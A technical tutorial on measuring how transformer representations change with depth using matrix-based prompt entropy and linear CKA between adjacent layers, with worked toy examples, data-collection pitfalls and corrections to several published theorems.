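# Entropy of tokenised inputs and linear CKA between adjacent layers: measuring without labels how a neural network changes information across depth

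## What the two measures are and what they are meant to show

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. These numbers are the layer's representation of the input. Researchers often plot two measures against depth to follow how the representation changes without using labelled data. One is the representation's entropy at each layer, which is low when the representation lies along a few directions and high when it spreads over many. The other is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similar the representations at two layers are from 0 to 1, and is used here to compare each layer with the next.

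Both measures take little compute because they need only the numbers that a network produces while it runs. One practical use is in speculative decoding, where a small language model drafts a few words ahead and a large one checks them. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used entropy and CKA together to pick which layers of the large model should feed the small one. A more ambitious use is to explain how a network changes information from layer to layer. It can be wrong to read a fall in entropy as compression or a drop in similarity as specialisation, though people tend to do both.

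### One sentence through a small transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Take the sentence "The ferry left early." A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, might cut it into five tokens: the four words and the full stop. Suppose that the transformer has four layers and holds three numbers for each token. (GPT-2 small, a common object of study, has twelve layers and holds 768.)

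Every token starts with a vector from a lookup table, usually combined with information about its position. At this point the vector for "ferry", say (2, 0, 1), does not depend on the other words in the sentence. In the first layer, tokens exchange information through attention, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) then transforms the result (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*). In a left-to-right language model, "ferry" can use information from "The" but not from "left", which comes later.

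The layer adds its results to the vector instead of overwriting it. If attention contributes (0, 1, 0) and the feed-forward network contributes (−1, 0, 1), "ferry" leaves the first layer as (1, 1, 2). This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. After the fourth layer, an output head converts each hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At "early", a decent model would give a full stop a fairly high probability.

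Researchers can take the reading at different points in a layer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) takes it before attention, after attention, and after the whole layer. For "ferry", the readings at those points are (2, 0, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Layer-by-layer curves usually use the third point.

The five hidden states at one layer form a table with five rows and three columns. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) sets out GPT-2's last layer in this way, with one row per token. The example has five such tables, one for the starting vectors and one after each layer. Entropy is computed from a single table, while adjacent-layer CKA compares a table with the next one.

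### With labels and without

The older way to find out what information a layer holds is to train a classifier on its features. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to the features at each layer of an image network to predict the image's category, leaving the network unchanged. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the error of these supervised probes on held-out images fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block to 31% after the sixteenth. The categories became easier to separate linearly with depth, although the training objective did not require this at intermediate layers.

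A probe tests for a specific property, such as whether a token is a noun. With enough labelled sentences, someone could train one on the small transformer and find the layer at which "ferry" becomes easy to classify. But the score depends on the probe as well as on the layer. Alain and Bengio also attached probes to an untrained network for handwritten digits, and random transformations alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) used 720 probes to read the digits of an arithmetic result from the residual stream, and a pattern that appeared with a small nonlinear probe was absent with a linear one. *ChaosProbe* (2026) lists the standard cautions: how powerful the probe is, how well the control tasks are designed, and whether the network uses the information that the probe recovers.

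With a label-free measure, researchers don't have to train a classifier or decide in advance which property to look for. Avoiding labels is less of an advantage than it once was, if the title of *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) is right. The drawback is that the measure doesn't identify what information has changed. The same fall in entropy between the second and third layers of the small transformer could occur because the hidden states have lined up by grammatical role, because they have lined up by topic, or because one token's vector has grown very large. Distinguishing these causes requires probes or interventions on the network.

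### Depth cannot add information about the input

The data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source, limits what either curve can mean. A layer that computes its output only from the previous layer's output cannot hold more information about the input than the previous layer does. Transformers meet this condition in ordinary use because each table of hidden states, even with the residual addition, depends only on the previous table and the fixed weights. *Flow of Information in Feed-Forward Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proves a related result, that the Shannon entropy of a whole layer, taken over the distribution of possible inputs, never rises with depth in a feed-forward network.

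This seems to conflict with the ResNet-50 result, where a classifier did better on the output of later layers. Alain and Bengio explain the apparent conflict with a picture of a lion. A hexadecimal dump of the image file contains everything the displayed image does, but a person who has to decide quickly whether to run can't use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the same point with encryption. An encrypted message carries the same information about any label as its plain text for a reader with unlimited computing power, but other readers can use more of that information once the message is decrypted. So most of what changes with depth is the form of the information, and how easily later layers can use it.

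The inequality applies to a whole layer, not to a single token's vector. Voita and colleagues estimated how much each token's vector reveals about the token it started from. In a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanked-out words, this information fell through most of the network and recovered in the top two layers. A single vector can regain lost information because attention brings it back from neighbouring tokens, but a whole layer cannot. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern with linear probes. Token identity was easy to read in early layers, hardest around mid-depth, and partly readable again later. But these probes measure how accessible the information is, which can rise and fall without any change in the total.

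Language models apparently lose very little information about their input as they process it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard left-to-right transformers, for all but a vanishingly small set of weights, different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same hidden state. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without an error, from the hidden states at one layer of GPT-2 small. Słowikowski and Majewski used a slower search on GPT-2's last layer and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. The proof has exceptions, such as when two vocabulary items have identical starting vectors, but someone would have to construct these deliberately.

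If the input remains recoverable at every layer, the true curve of information about the input is flat. Plotted entropy curves are not flat, and in many language models they dip in the middle and then rise. The rise alone rules them out as a measure of how much information a layer holds about the input. Multiplying the first column of the ferry table by ten shows how entropy can change when information does not. The multiplication can be undone, and *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) lists invariance to invertible transformations among the basic properties of mutual information, the standard measure of what one variable reveals about another. Yet the hidden states now lie much closer to a single direction, so their entropy falls.

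### Compression and specialisation

For these measures, compression means the concentration of hidden states in few directions. A fall in entropy from one layer to a later one is supposed to indicate it. Skean, Arefin and colleagues gave this interpretation its current form in *Layer by Layer* (2025). They found a marked mid-depth dip in entropy in Pythia, a family of left-to-right language models, and a much milder change in BERT, which processes a sentence in both directions at once. They also describe the dip as filtering and discarding information, which is a stronger claim than the measure supports.

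A similar confusion arose in the late 2010s, when researchers argued over whether networks compress their inputs during training. Geiger (2020) reviewed the conflicting results in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*. Much of the reported compression was compatible with points shrinking or clustering together in space, whereas a real loss of information could often be ruled out. These effects were still worth studying, as long as they were described as geometric. Geiger added that estimates of mutual information need not obey the data processing inequality, even though the true quantities do.

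Specialisation means that a layer, or a run of layers, does work that others do not. Adjacent-layer CKA is meant to show this as a drop in similarity where one kind of processing gives way to another. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies linear CKA in this way, but to vectors for vocabulary items rather than to the tokens of a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, an initial transition is largely complete by layer 4, and a coherent block follows that lasts until the final layers. The study uses four other diagnostics alongside CKA to determine what the block does. Goel and colleagues, working with hidden states from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, also found high similarity nearly everywhere except at the first and last layers. They call the regions between sharp changes "compartments".

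Similarity between layers is weak evidence about specialisation, because CKA compares the representations before and after a layer rather than the computation the layer performs. Each layer adds its update to a running sum. When the update is small relative to the sum, the representations before and after will look almost identical, however distinctive or necessary the update is. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) warns that high similarity need not imply that two layers repeat the same computation.

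### Several quantities share the name entropy

"Entropy of a tokenised input" has no single agreed definition. It usually refers to prompt entropy, which Skean and colleagues compute over the tokens of one prompt at one layer, from the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the token vectors. Rizwan and colleagues call this "input (prompt) entropy". Skean and colleagues also define a dataset entropy, which averages each prompt's token vectors into one vector and measures the spread across prompts. The two entropies can disagree because a model can squeeze the tokens of each prompt together while keeping the prompts well apart.

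"Entropy of tokenised inputs" could literally mean the entropy of the tokens themselves. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) computes this from how often each token occurs in a tokenised corpus, without using hidden states. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) examines how a corpus's entropy changes with the "depth of tokenisation", which is unrelated to the depth of a network's layers.

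Attention entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention over the others. Ballout (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, interprets low values as focused attention and found the lowest at layer 6 of a twelve-layer model, where tokens attended mainly to the operators in a symbolic task. A token in the ferry sentence could attend to a single neighbour while the five hidden states stay spread out, or attend widely while the hidden states are close together.

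The entropy of next-token predictions is also a different quantity. It measures how evenly the model distributes probability over the vocabulary at the output. *AlgBench* (2026) calls this "token entropy", but *TopK Language Models* (2025) uses that name for the spread of one neuron's activity across the vocabulary. Goel and colleagues distinguish predictive entropy from matrix-based entropy. They use predictive entropy to discard positions where the next token is nearly certain, then compute matrix-based entropy on the remaining hidden states.

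Some researchers estimate Shannon entropy from hidden states, which requires first turning continuous vectors into discrete symbols. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) defends this step by arguing that the continuous alternative, differential entropy, is unbounded and changes under linear transformations. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) converts hidden states to binary codes and reports that their entropy grows with depth. This growth is consistent with the data processing inequality because the entropy is measured only at the last token, which gathers information from the other tokens through the layers.

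Prompt entropy is most easily confused with the entropy in *Entropy-Lens*, which also gives one curve over depth. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) pass a token's hidden state after each layer straight through the model's output head, a technique called the logit lens. They then compute the entropy of the resulting prediction, which is the one the model would make if it stopped at that layer. They interpret a rise from one layer to the next as expansion, meaning more candidates for the next token, and a fall as pruning. In four models, the change in entropy tracked the change in the number of leading candidates, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88. The curves also grouped by model family more than by size. The conference abstract reports that skipping the layers with the strongest expansion usually hurt multiple-choice accuracy more than skipping those with the strongest pruning.

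Prediction entropy and matrix-based entropy can move in opposite directions across depth. Ali and colleagues found that the entropy of Llama models' intermediate predictions starts low, rises to a long plateau and falls at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Goel and colleagues found that matrix-based entropy is high at the first layer, drops sharply, then climbs to a peak around layer 27. A reader who confused the two measures could take this early drop, or "compression", to mean that the model is narrowing its range of candidate tokens, when that range is about to widen.

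## Choosing the inputs and collecting the hidden states

Two people can run the same model, use the same formulas and still draw different curves. One may have recorded each layer's update before it was added to the residual stream, or kept the first token when the other discarded it. The formulas don't specify these choices, and some of them can change a curve more than the effects researchers are looking for.

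### Tokens or prompts as rows

For prompt entropy, each row of the table represents one token. This measure is useful for studying how a layer treats the tokens within a text, and researchers usually average it over many prompts. For dataset entropy, each row represents a whole prompt. The full collection gives one value per layer, which helps show how well that layer keeps texts apart.

A small example shows how far prompt entropy and dataset entropy can diverge. Suppose a model holds three numbers per token and receives three prompts of three tokens each. At some layer, every token of the first prompt has the vector (1, 0, 0), every token of the second has (0, 1, 0) and every token of the third has (0, 0, 1). Each prompt lies along one direction, so its prompt entropy is 0. The three prompt means are perpendicular and equally long, so dataset entropy is at its maximum, ln 3, or 1.10 nats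 (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Now suppose instead that every prompt contains all three vectors, once each. Each prompt then has a prompt entropy of 1.10 nats, but dataset entropy is 0 because the means are identical.

Skean and colleagues nevertheless state a theorem that links high prompt entropy to faster-growing dataset entropy. It assumes idealised data and token vectors of length one. The proof also omits the step that scales the eigenvalues to sum to one, although their definition of entropy includes it. If the step is included, N prompts whose means point in random, nearly perpendicular directions have a dataset entropy of about ln N whether prompt entropy is high or low, so neither entropy can be reliably inferred from the other.

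CKA compares two tables row by row, so each row must hold the same token or prompt at both layers. *LastOPD* (2026), a study of training one model to match another's hidden states, samples token positions from 200 texts once and reuses them at every layer. Pooling tokens from many texts is convenient, but the score then mixes differences between texts with differences between tokens within a text. Some earlier researchers instead joined all the token vectors of an input into one very long row. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) rejects such rows as hard to interpret and takes a single token position from each of 100 inputs.

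Goel and colleagues cut the token sequence into blocks of 32 and average across blocks and prompts, which leaves 32 rows per layer regardless of how much text goes in. Each row blends many unrelated tokens. This may be fine for ranking layers, but the resulting entropies are not comparable with the prompt entropies in other papers.

### Reading before or after the addition

In the small transformer, a researcher can record the hidden state for "ferry" after the first layer, (1, 1, 2), which reflects everything the model has accumulated up to that point. They can instead record the output of one component, such as the (0, 1, 0) from attention, which reflects only what that component added to the hidden state.

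Whether entropy dips depends largely on where in each layer the hidden states are collected. Skean and colleagues measured entropy at several points inside each transformer layer. (In the caption of their plot, they label the quantity effective rank, a related count of directions.) The outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network often showed only mild compression before they were added to the residual stream, and the marked drop appeared after the addition.

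They conclude that residual connections act as a kind of noise filter, but unequal vector lengths may be a simpler explanation. A running sum keeps what earlier layers added to it, so if one early layer adds a huge vector for one token, the sum can still contain that vector at every later layer, while the outputs of later components need not. Their results give some support to this. The points with mild compression apparently include the normalisation step before attention, which takes in the whole running sum but rescales each token's vector to a similar size. If compression is mild there and strong in the sum itself, unequal vector lengths probably account for much of it.

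The addition affects CKA in the opposite direction, making neighbouring layers look more alike. Verma, Murray and Duh (2025), in *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, avoided this by comparing feed-forward outputs before the layer adds them to the shared sum. They used about 10,000 tokens or image patches for each of three models: GPT-2 Large, an image classifier and a Chinese–English translator. All three still had clear regions of high similarity, which the addition could not easily explain. The attention outputs did not show the same pattern.

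One reason to keep using the usual whole-layer output is that it exists in every architecture. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), which uses linear CKA to train low-precision models, takes the output of each block after the block's update has been added. It excludes attention weights partly because some architectures have blocks without attention. But the updates themselves are the better choice for testing whether two layers contribute similar updates.

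The last layer needs a separate check. Many models normalise the final hidden states before the output head, and some software returns the last layer's states after this step but the states of all other layers without it. A sudden change at the end of the curve may then come from where the software reads the states.

### Repetition, randomness and length

The choice of text also matters. Skean and colleagues fed deliberately odd prompts to Pythia-410M. They took 1,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and replaced each token with probability p, as described in *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work.

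In the repetition test, the replacement came from the same prompt. At p = 0.5, a sentence about the first gold dollars became mostly repetitions of the word "Mint". Entropy fell as p rose, most sharply in the middle layers. The researchers inferred that the model detects repetition and discards redundant information.

Some of this fall can exist before the first layer runs. If 128 different tokens have starting vectors that are equally long and perpendicular to each other, their entropy is ln 128, or 4.85 nats. Replacing 64 of them with copies of one new token moves half of the total weight onto a single direction and leaves the other half spread over 64 directions, so entropy drops to 2.77 nats. A fair test compares each layer with the starting vectors of the same altered prompt, because only the part of the fall that develops with depth can be attributed to the model's layers. The effect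 is concentrated in the middle layers, which suggests that some of the fall does develop with depth.

When tokens in the prompt were replaced with random ones from the whole vocabulary, entropy rose, mainly in the first few layers. Skean and colleagues take this to show that early layers are sensitive to noise and deeper layers are more robust. But ordinary English often repeats words like "the", while random tokens seldom repeat, so a randomised prompt also starts with more distinct vectors, which could itself raise entropy.

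Longer prompts also raised entropy, which has an upper limit in any model. A table with N rows and D columns has at most as many independent directions as the smaller of N and D. Entropy is highest when those directions share the weight equally, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of that smaller number. In a model with a width of at least 1,024, the maximum is 4.85 nats for a prompt of 128 tokens and 6.93 for one of 1,024. An entropy of 3.4 nats is therefore 70% of the maximum for the shorter prompt and 49% for the longer one. In GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, the maximum never exceeds 6.64 nats, however long the prompt is.

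Dividing by the ceiling makes prompts of different lengths easier to compare, but it doesn't remove the effect of length. Skean and colleagues report that normalised entropy still grew with the number of tokens, though sublinearly. Context length can matter even when the number of rows is constant. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* applies a different entropy estimate to Llama 3.2-1B, using one token position from each of 262,144 texts. At each layer, the estimate rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off. Cutting every prompt to the same length is the cleanest solution.

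The subject of the text seems to matter less, at least for the large dip in the middle of many models. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the dip on school mathematics problems, then on 5,000 examples each of code, web prose and harder mathematics, and found very similar curves.

### The first token, padding and chat templates

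Many tokenisers put a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text. Its hidden state can become thousands of times longer than the others, which is enough to pull prompt entropy close to zero. The token can also distort dataset entropy. In a left-to-right model, the first token's hidden state does not depend on the tokens after it, so it is the same in every prompt. If that vector is a thousand times longer than the rest, it dominates the mean of a 128-token prompt, and very different prompts end up with nearly the same mean.

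Each curve is therefore worth computing both with and without this token. The way to exclude it is to delete its row after the run, because leaving the token out of the input changes what the model computes for all the others, and another token may take over its role. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues caution that models with no explicit first token, or with extreme states in other positions, may behave differently. Printing the length of every token's vector at a middle layer takes a minute and shows which rows are extreme.

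Extreme values can concentrate in columns as well as rows. In the models that *LastOPD* examines, the largest column's average activation was 32 to 83 times the median column's. The study repeats its CKA comparison after removing the top 1% of columns, which is a useful second check.

Padding can also distort the measurements. To process several prompts together, software fills the shorter ones with meaningless tokens, which the model ignores only if it receives an attention mask that marks them. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, simulated the mistake of leaving them unmasked. They put between 1 and 128 padding tokens before each of 128 ordinary prompts and compared the hidden states with those from unpadded runs. The states shifted considerably in two Llama-2 models and two small Qwen models, and very little in Gemma. Even with a correct mask, the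 output table still has rows for the padding positions, and the researcher has to delete them. When the padding comes first, code that drops the first row to exclude the special token will drop a padding row and keep the special token.

The chat template for an instruction-tuned model wraps the user's text in role names and markers for the start and end of each turn. If a template added 20 tokens to the five in "The ferry left early.", four-fifths of the rows would come from the template. The tokens before the user's text would also have the same hidden states in every prompt. Without the template, the input would no longer match the format the model was trained on, so it makes more sense to keep the template and compute the measures on the user's tokens alone. Goel and colleagues select rows more narrowly, keeping only the 30% of positions where the model's next-token prediction is least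 certain.

### Precision and the number of prompts

Models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, commonly fp16 or bf16. The fp16 format is more precise but cannot hold a number above 65,504, while bf16 has a far larger range but only seven fraction bits (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026). The choice probably has little effect on the overall shape of a curve. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares TinyLlama-1.1B's hidden states in the two formats over 50 prompts and reports a relative difference of 0.39% at the first layer and below 1.3% at all 22 layers.

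Numerical precision matters more for the smallest directions. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) found only 757 directions in the final hidden states of GPT-2 small, instead of the expected 768. In 64-bit arithmetic all 768 appeared, although the last dozen or so were very small. This difference in precision would change a count of directions by 11 but would hardly change the entropy, which weights each direction by its share of the total.

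The arithmetic after the run is a bigger danger, because dot products involve squares, and in fp16 the square of any number above about 256 overflows. In bf16, numbers near 1,000 are four apart, so adding 1 to a coordinate of 1,000 leaves it unchanged. Comparing adjacent layers depends on small updates like this. Converting the hidden states to 32 or 64 bits before multiplying prevents the overflow, but it can't restore updates that were already rounded away inside the model. Batch size also changes results slightly because it changes the order in which numbers are added, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* finds that it barely affects the hidden states of prompts.

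Published curves are based on very different numbers of prompts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues averaged over about 7,500 for their main models but used a single prompt for those with 70 to 120 billion parameters. If entropy at some layer varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, the standard error of the mean is 0.06 with 50 prompts and 0.01 with 1,000. Fifty prompts would therefore be enough to detect a dip of two nats, but not a change of 0.05. The number needed also depends on the layer. In Qwen3-4B, Goel and colleagues found the most variation between prompts in the first and last layers. Small samples also bias the usual CKA estimate upwards.

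A mean can mislead even with thousands of prompts. Skean and colleagues found that the distribution of prompt entropy had two separate peaks in some middle layers of transformers, most clearly on medical questions. The mean then falls between the peaks, where there may be few prompts. The researchers checked prompt length, difficulty and overlap with the training data, and none explained the split. Plotting the distribution at a few layers would reveal such a pattern.

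Storage can limit the sample size before computing time does. The hidden states of one 1,024-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B take about 280 megabytes in 16-bit form, and *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports about three terabytes of saved data, most of it hidden states and measurements derived from them. For prompt entropy, the program only needs to save one number per layer for each prompt and can discard the hidden states before the next one.

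### What to report

To repeat a curve, another researcher needs to know:

- the exact model and tokeniser, and the number format used for the run and for the later arithmetic;
- the reading point, stated as precisely as in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, which specifies the residual stream after the full block and rules out readings before normalisation or from attention or the feed-forward network alone;
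- what one row represents, and any averaging or sampling of tokens;
- the source of the text, the filtering rules, the number of prompts and their lengths after cutting;
- whether the input included a special first token, padding or a chat template, and which of these stayed in the table;
- the base of the logarithm, and whether the values are raw or divided by their ceiling;
- the spread across prompts at each layer, along with the mean.

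## Computing the entropy of a tokenised input at each layer

Prompt entropy takes only a few lines of code once the hidden states are in a table with one row per token. It measures how evenly the tokens spread over perpendicular directions. Researchers use the name "prompt entropy" for slightly different calculations, and some use "entropy" for a count of discrete codes, which can rise where prompt entropy falls.

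### From hidden states to a curve

For one prompt at one layer, the steps are:

1. Stack the T token vectors into a table Z with T rows and D columns, where D is the model's width.
2. Form the Gram matrix K = ZZᵀ, which holds the dot product of every pair of tokens.
3. Find the eigenvalues of K. Each one gives the total squared length of the tokens along one of a set of perpendicular directions.
4. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to one.
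5. Compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, counting a share of zero as zero.
6. To compare prompts of different lengths, divide S by its ceiling, the logarithm of the smaller of T and D.

Repeating this for every layer and prompt, then averaging over prompts, gives one value per layer to plot against depth. The small transformer's curve would have five points.

Suppose that four tokens have two features each, and that their hidden states are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square. Their Gram matrix is:

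```
 2   0   0  -2
 0   2  -2   0
 0  -2   2   0
-2   0   0   2
```

Its eigenvalues are 4, 4, 0 and 0, so two directions each have half of the total. The entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for vectors with two features.

Now suppose a layer multiplies the first feature by three. The square becomes a rectangle with corners at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The nonzero eigenvalues are now 36 and 4, their shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.325 nats. A later layer could undo the change by dividing the first feature by three, so the network has lost no information. No two tokens have moved closer together, and some are farther apart.

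Rotating the feature axes, multiplying the whole table by a constant or shuffling its rows does not change prompt entropy. Because the order of the rows doesn't matter, word order can affect the measure only through its effect on the hidden states.

Skean and colleagues point out that ZᵀZ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as ZZᵀ but only D rows, so it takes less computation when a prompt has more tokens than Z has columns. Standard numerical software can also compute the singular value decomposition of Z without forming either matrix. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues.

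Shannon entropy belongs to the family of Rényi entropies. The Rényi entropy of order α is ln(Σ pᵢ^α)/(1 − α), which approaches Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. Lower orders give more weight to directions with small shares. As α approaches 0, the entropy approaches the logarithm of the number of directions with a nonzero share, which is 0.693 for the rectangle. The rectangle's entropy is 0.198 at order 2 and approaches 0.105 at very high orders, where it depends only on the largest share. In an appendix, Skean and colleagues wrongly state that small eigenvalues contribute more as α grows.

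Order 2 is easier to compute because it requires no eigenvalues. We can calculate it by adding up the squares of all the entries in K, dividing by the square of the diagonal's sum, and taking the negative logarithm. For the rectangle this is −ln(1,312/1,600), again 0.198. Most published curves for language models use order 1, so an order-2 curve will sit lower even for the same hidden states.

### Where the formula comes from

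In *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012) measure entropy from a sample without first estimating the underlying probability distribution. They compute a kernel matrix, which is a table of similarity scores between all pairs of data points, and apply Rényi's entropy formula to its eigenvalues. They prove that the result has matrix versions of the properties Rényi required of an entropy. It reaches its maximum of log₂ n bits when all n points are entirely dissimilar, and it is zero when the matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue. At order 1, the formula matches the von Neumann entropy of quantum physics.

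The theory behind this entropy favours kernels such as the Gaussian, which compares two points by the distance between them. Skean and colleagues instead use the plain dot product, citing the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models encode high-level concepts along linear directions. The two kernels can give very different results. For the points (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0), the entropy is near ln 4, or 1.386 nats, with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which treats them as four different points, but zero with the dot product, because they all lie along one direction.

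Dot products also don't meet the conditions for some of the theory. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues define the joint entropy of two sets of measurements by multiplying their kernel matrices entry by entry, then use it to define mutual information. Their proofs require matrices with no negative entries and equal values along the diagonal. The square's Gram matrix has negative entries, and token vectors of different lengths give unequal diagonal values.

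This can give a joint entropy lower than the entropy of one layer alone, which is impossible for the Shannon entropy of discrete variables. Suppose two tokens have hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 1) at one layer, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the next. The layers' entropies are 0.325 and 0.693 nats, but multiplying their Gram matrices entry by entry gives a joint entropy of 0.325 nats. Anyone who wants the mutual information between layers therefore can't simply reuse the Gram matrices from prompt entropy.

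### Centring and scaling the rows

Skean and colleagues credit prompt entropy to *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024), but their formula omits two steps used in that paper. Wei and colleagues first subtract the prompt's average token vector from each row, then scale each row to length one.

The extra steps do not change the entropy of the square or the rectangle, because their rows already average to zero and have equal lengths. But if a layer adds 10 to every token's first feature, the square moves without changing shape. The raw rows then point in nearly the same direction, and their entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.055 nats. Centring brings it back to 0.693. So a fall in raw prompt entropy may only mean that a layer has added the same large vector to every token.

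Centring before scaling can give a misleadingly low entropy when one token vector is far longer than the others. For a prompt of 128 token vectors at right angles to each other, one of length 1,000 and the rest of length 1, the raw entropy is about 0.002 nats. The long vector dominates the average, which is about eight units long, so subtracting the average leaves all the other rows pointing in almost the same direction. After scaling, the entropy is still only about 0.16 nats. Deleting the long row before centring raises it to 4.84 nats.

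Wei and colleagues use the measure to compare the final hidden states of a trained model with those of an untrained copy, rather than to compare layers. They interpret the reduction in the measure as noise that training has removed. In Meta's OPT models, the reduction mostly grew with model size. On a set of questions about everyday physical situations, it rose from 4.6 effective dimensions at 125 million parameters to 7.3 at 13 billion, while accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. The trend was less regular on a set of science questions. With five models from one family, almost anything that grows with size would correlate with accuracy, so this is weak evidence that the measure captures noise.

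The entropies of all sentences are also averaged before the result is converted to a number of dimensions. If one prompt uses 2 directions evenly and another uses 200 evenly, averaging their entropies first gives 20 effective dimensions, whereas converting each entropy first and then averaging the counts gives 101.

### Dataset entropy

Centring matters even more for dataset entropy, which applies the same formula to the prompt means, because averaging shrinks the differences between tokens but keeps whatever they share. Suppose each token vector is the sum of a shared vector and an individual one, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. In the mean of 100 tokens, the shared part still has length 1, but the individual part has length 0.1. For 1,000 such prompts in a wide enough model, the raw dataset entropy is only 0.12 nats, although the prompts differ in 1,000 separate directions.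 Centring raises it to nearly the maximum of 6.91 nats.

Each layer has only one dataset entropy, so its precision can't be judged from the spread across prompts. Splitting the prompts into equal, non-overlapping groups and computing the entropy of each gives a rough idea of how much the value varies. The bootstrap is less suitable because it resamples prompts with replacement, and repeated prompts lower the entropy.

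Skean and colleagues also present an inequality in which the Shannon entropy of the representation is at least as large as its mutual information with the input. They describe dataset entropy as analogous to this Shannon entropy, but dataset entropy can be smaller than the mutual information. If four equally likely prompts have the means (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0), the representation identifies each prompt perfectly, so its mutual information with the input is 1.386 nats, but its dataset entropy is zero.

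### Effective rank

The exponential of an entropy is often easier to interpret than the entropy itself, because it gives the number of equally used directions that would produce the same entropy. It is 2 for the square and 1.38 for the rectangle. Researchers often call this number the effective rank, but the term originally referred to a different calculation.

*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) defines the effective rank of a matrix as the exponential of the Shannon entropy of its singular values, after each is divided by their sum. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. The rectangle has singular values 6 and 2, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the effective rank is 1.75. Matrix-based entropy uses the squares of the singular values, 36 and 4, which gives the larger direction a greater share.

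Effective rank is never less than the exponential of matrix-based entropy, because squaring a set of unequal shares and rescaling them to sum to one makes them more uneven, which lowers their entropy. The two measures are equal only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Skean and colleagues state the opposite inequality as a theorem, but the rectangle is a counterexample, since its effective rank is 1.75 and the exponential of its matrix-based entropy is 1.38.

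The proof makes a scaling mistake. It rescales the singular values and the eigenvalues separately so that each set sums to one, but still assumes that each eigenvalue is the square of its singular value. In the rectangle, the largest rescaled singular value is 0.75, whose square is 0.56, but the largest rescaled eigenvalue is 0.9. The proof then concludes that every rescaled singular value is at least as large as its rescaled eigenvalue. Since both sets sum to one, this is possible only if they are identical.

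The error affects how to interpret a high effective rank. A high effective rank does not imply high entropy, although Skean and colleagues infer that it does. For example, a table with one singular value of 100 and 999 singular values of 1 has an effective rank of about 723, but the exponential of its matrix-based entropy is 2.5. High entropy does guarantee a high effective rank. The error does not affect the paper's entropy curves, which are computed without the theorem.

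Both numbers can be called effective rank, but they are the effective ranks of different matrices. The singular values of the covariance table ZᵀZ are its eigenvalues, so its effective rank equals the exponential of matrix-based entropy. Wei and colleagues use the term in this sense, after centring and scaling, and so does a conference presentation of Skean and colleagues' work, which describes prompt entropy as the effective rank of the token covariance matrix. A paper that reports effective rank needs to specify whether the value is for Z or ZᵀZ.

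### Counting discrete codes

A more literal way to compute the entropy of hidden states is to turn each one into a discrete code, count how often each code occurs, and apply Shannon's formula to the frequencies. The simplest method is binning, which cuts the range of each feature into intervals and records which interval each value falls into. Clustering instead assigns each hidden state to the nearest of k cluster centres, so the entropy can't exceed ln k.

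Binning can give almost any result for the change from square to rectangle:

| Method | Square | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix-based entropy | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Bins with edges at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Bins with edges at −6, −2, 2 and 6 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Three equal bins across the layer's range, plus a 10% margin | 1.386 | 0.693 |

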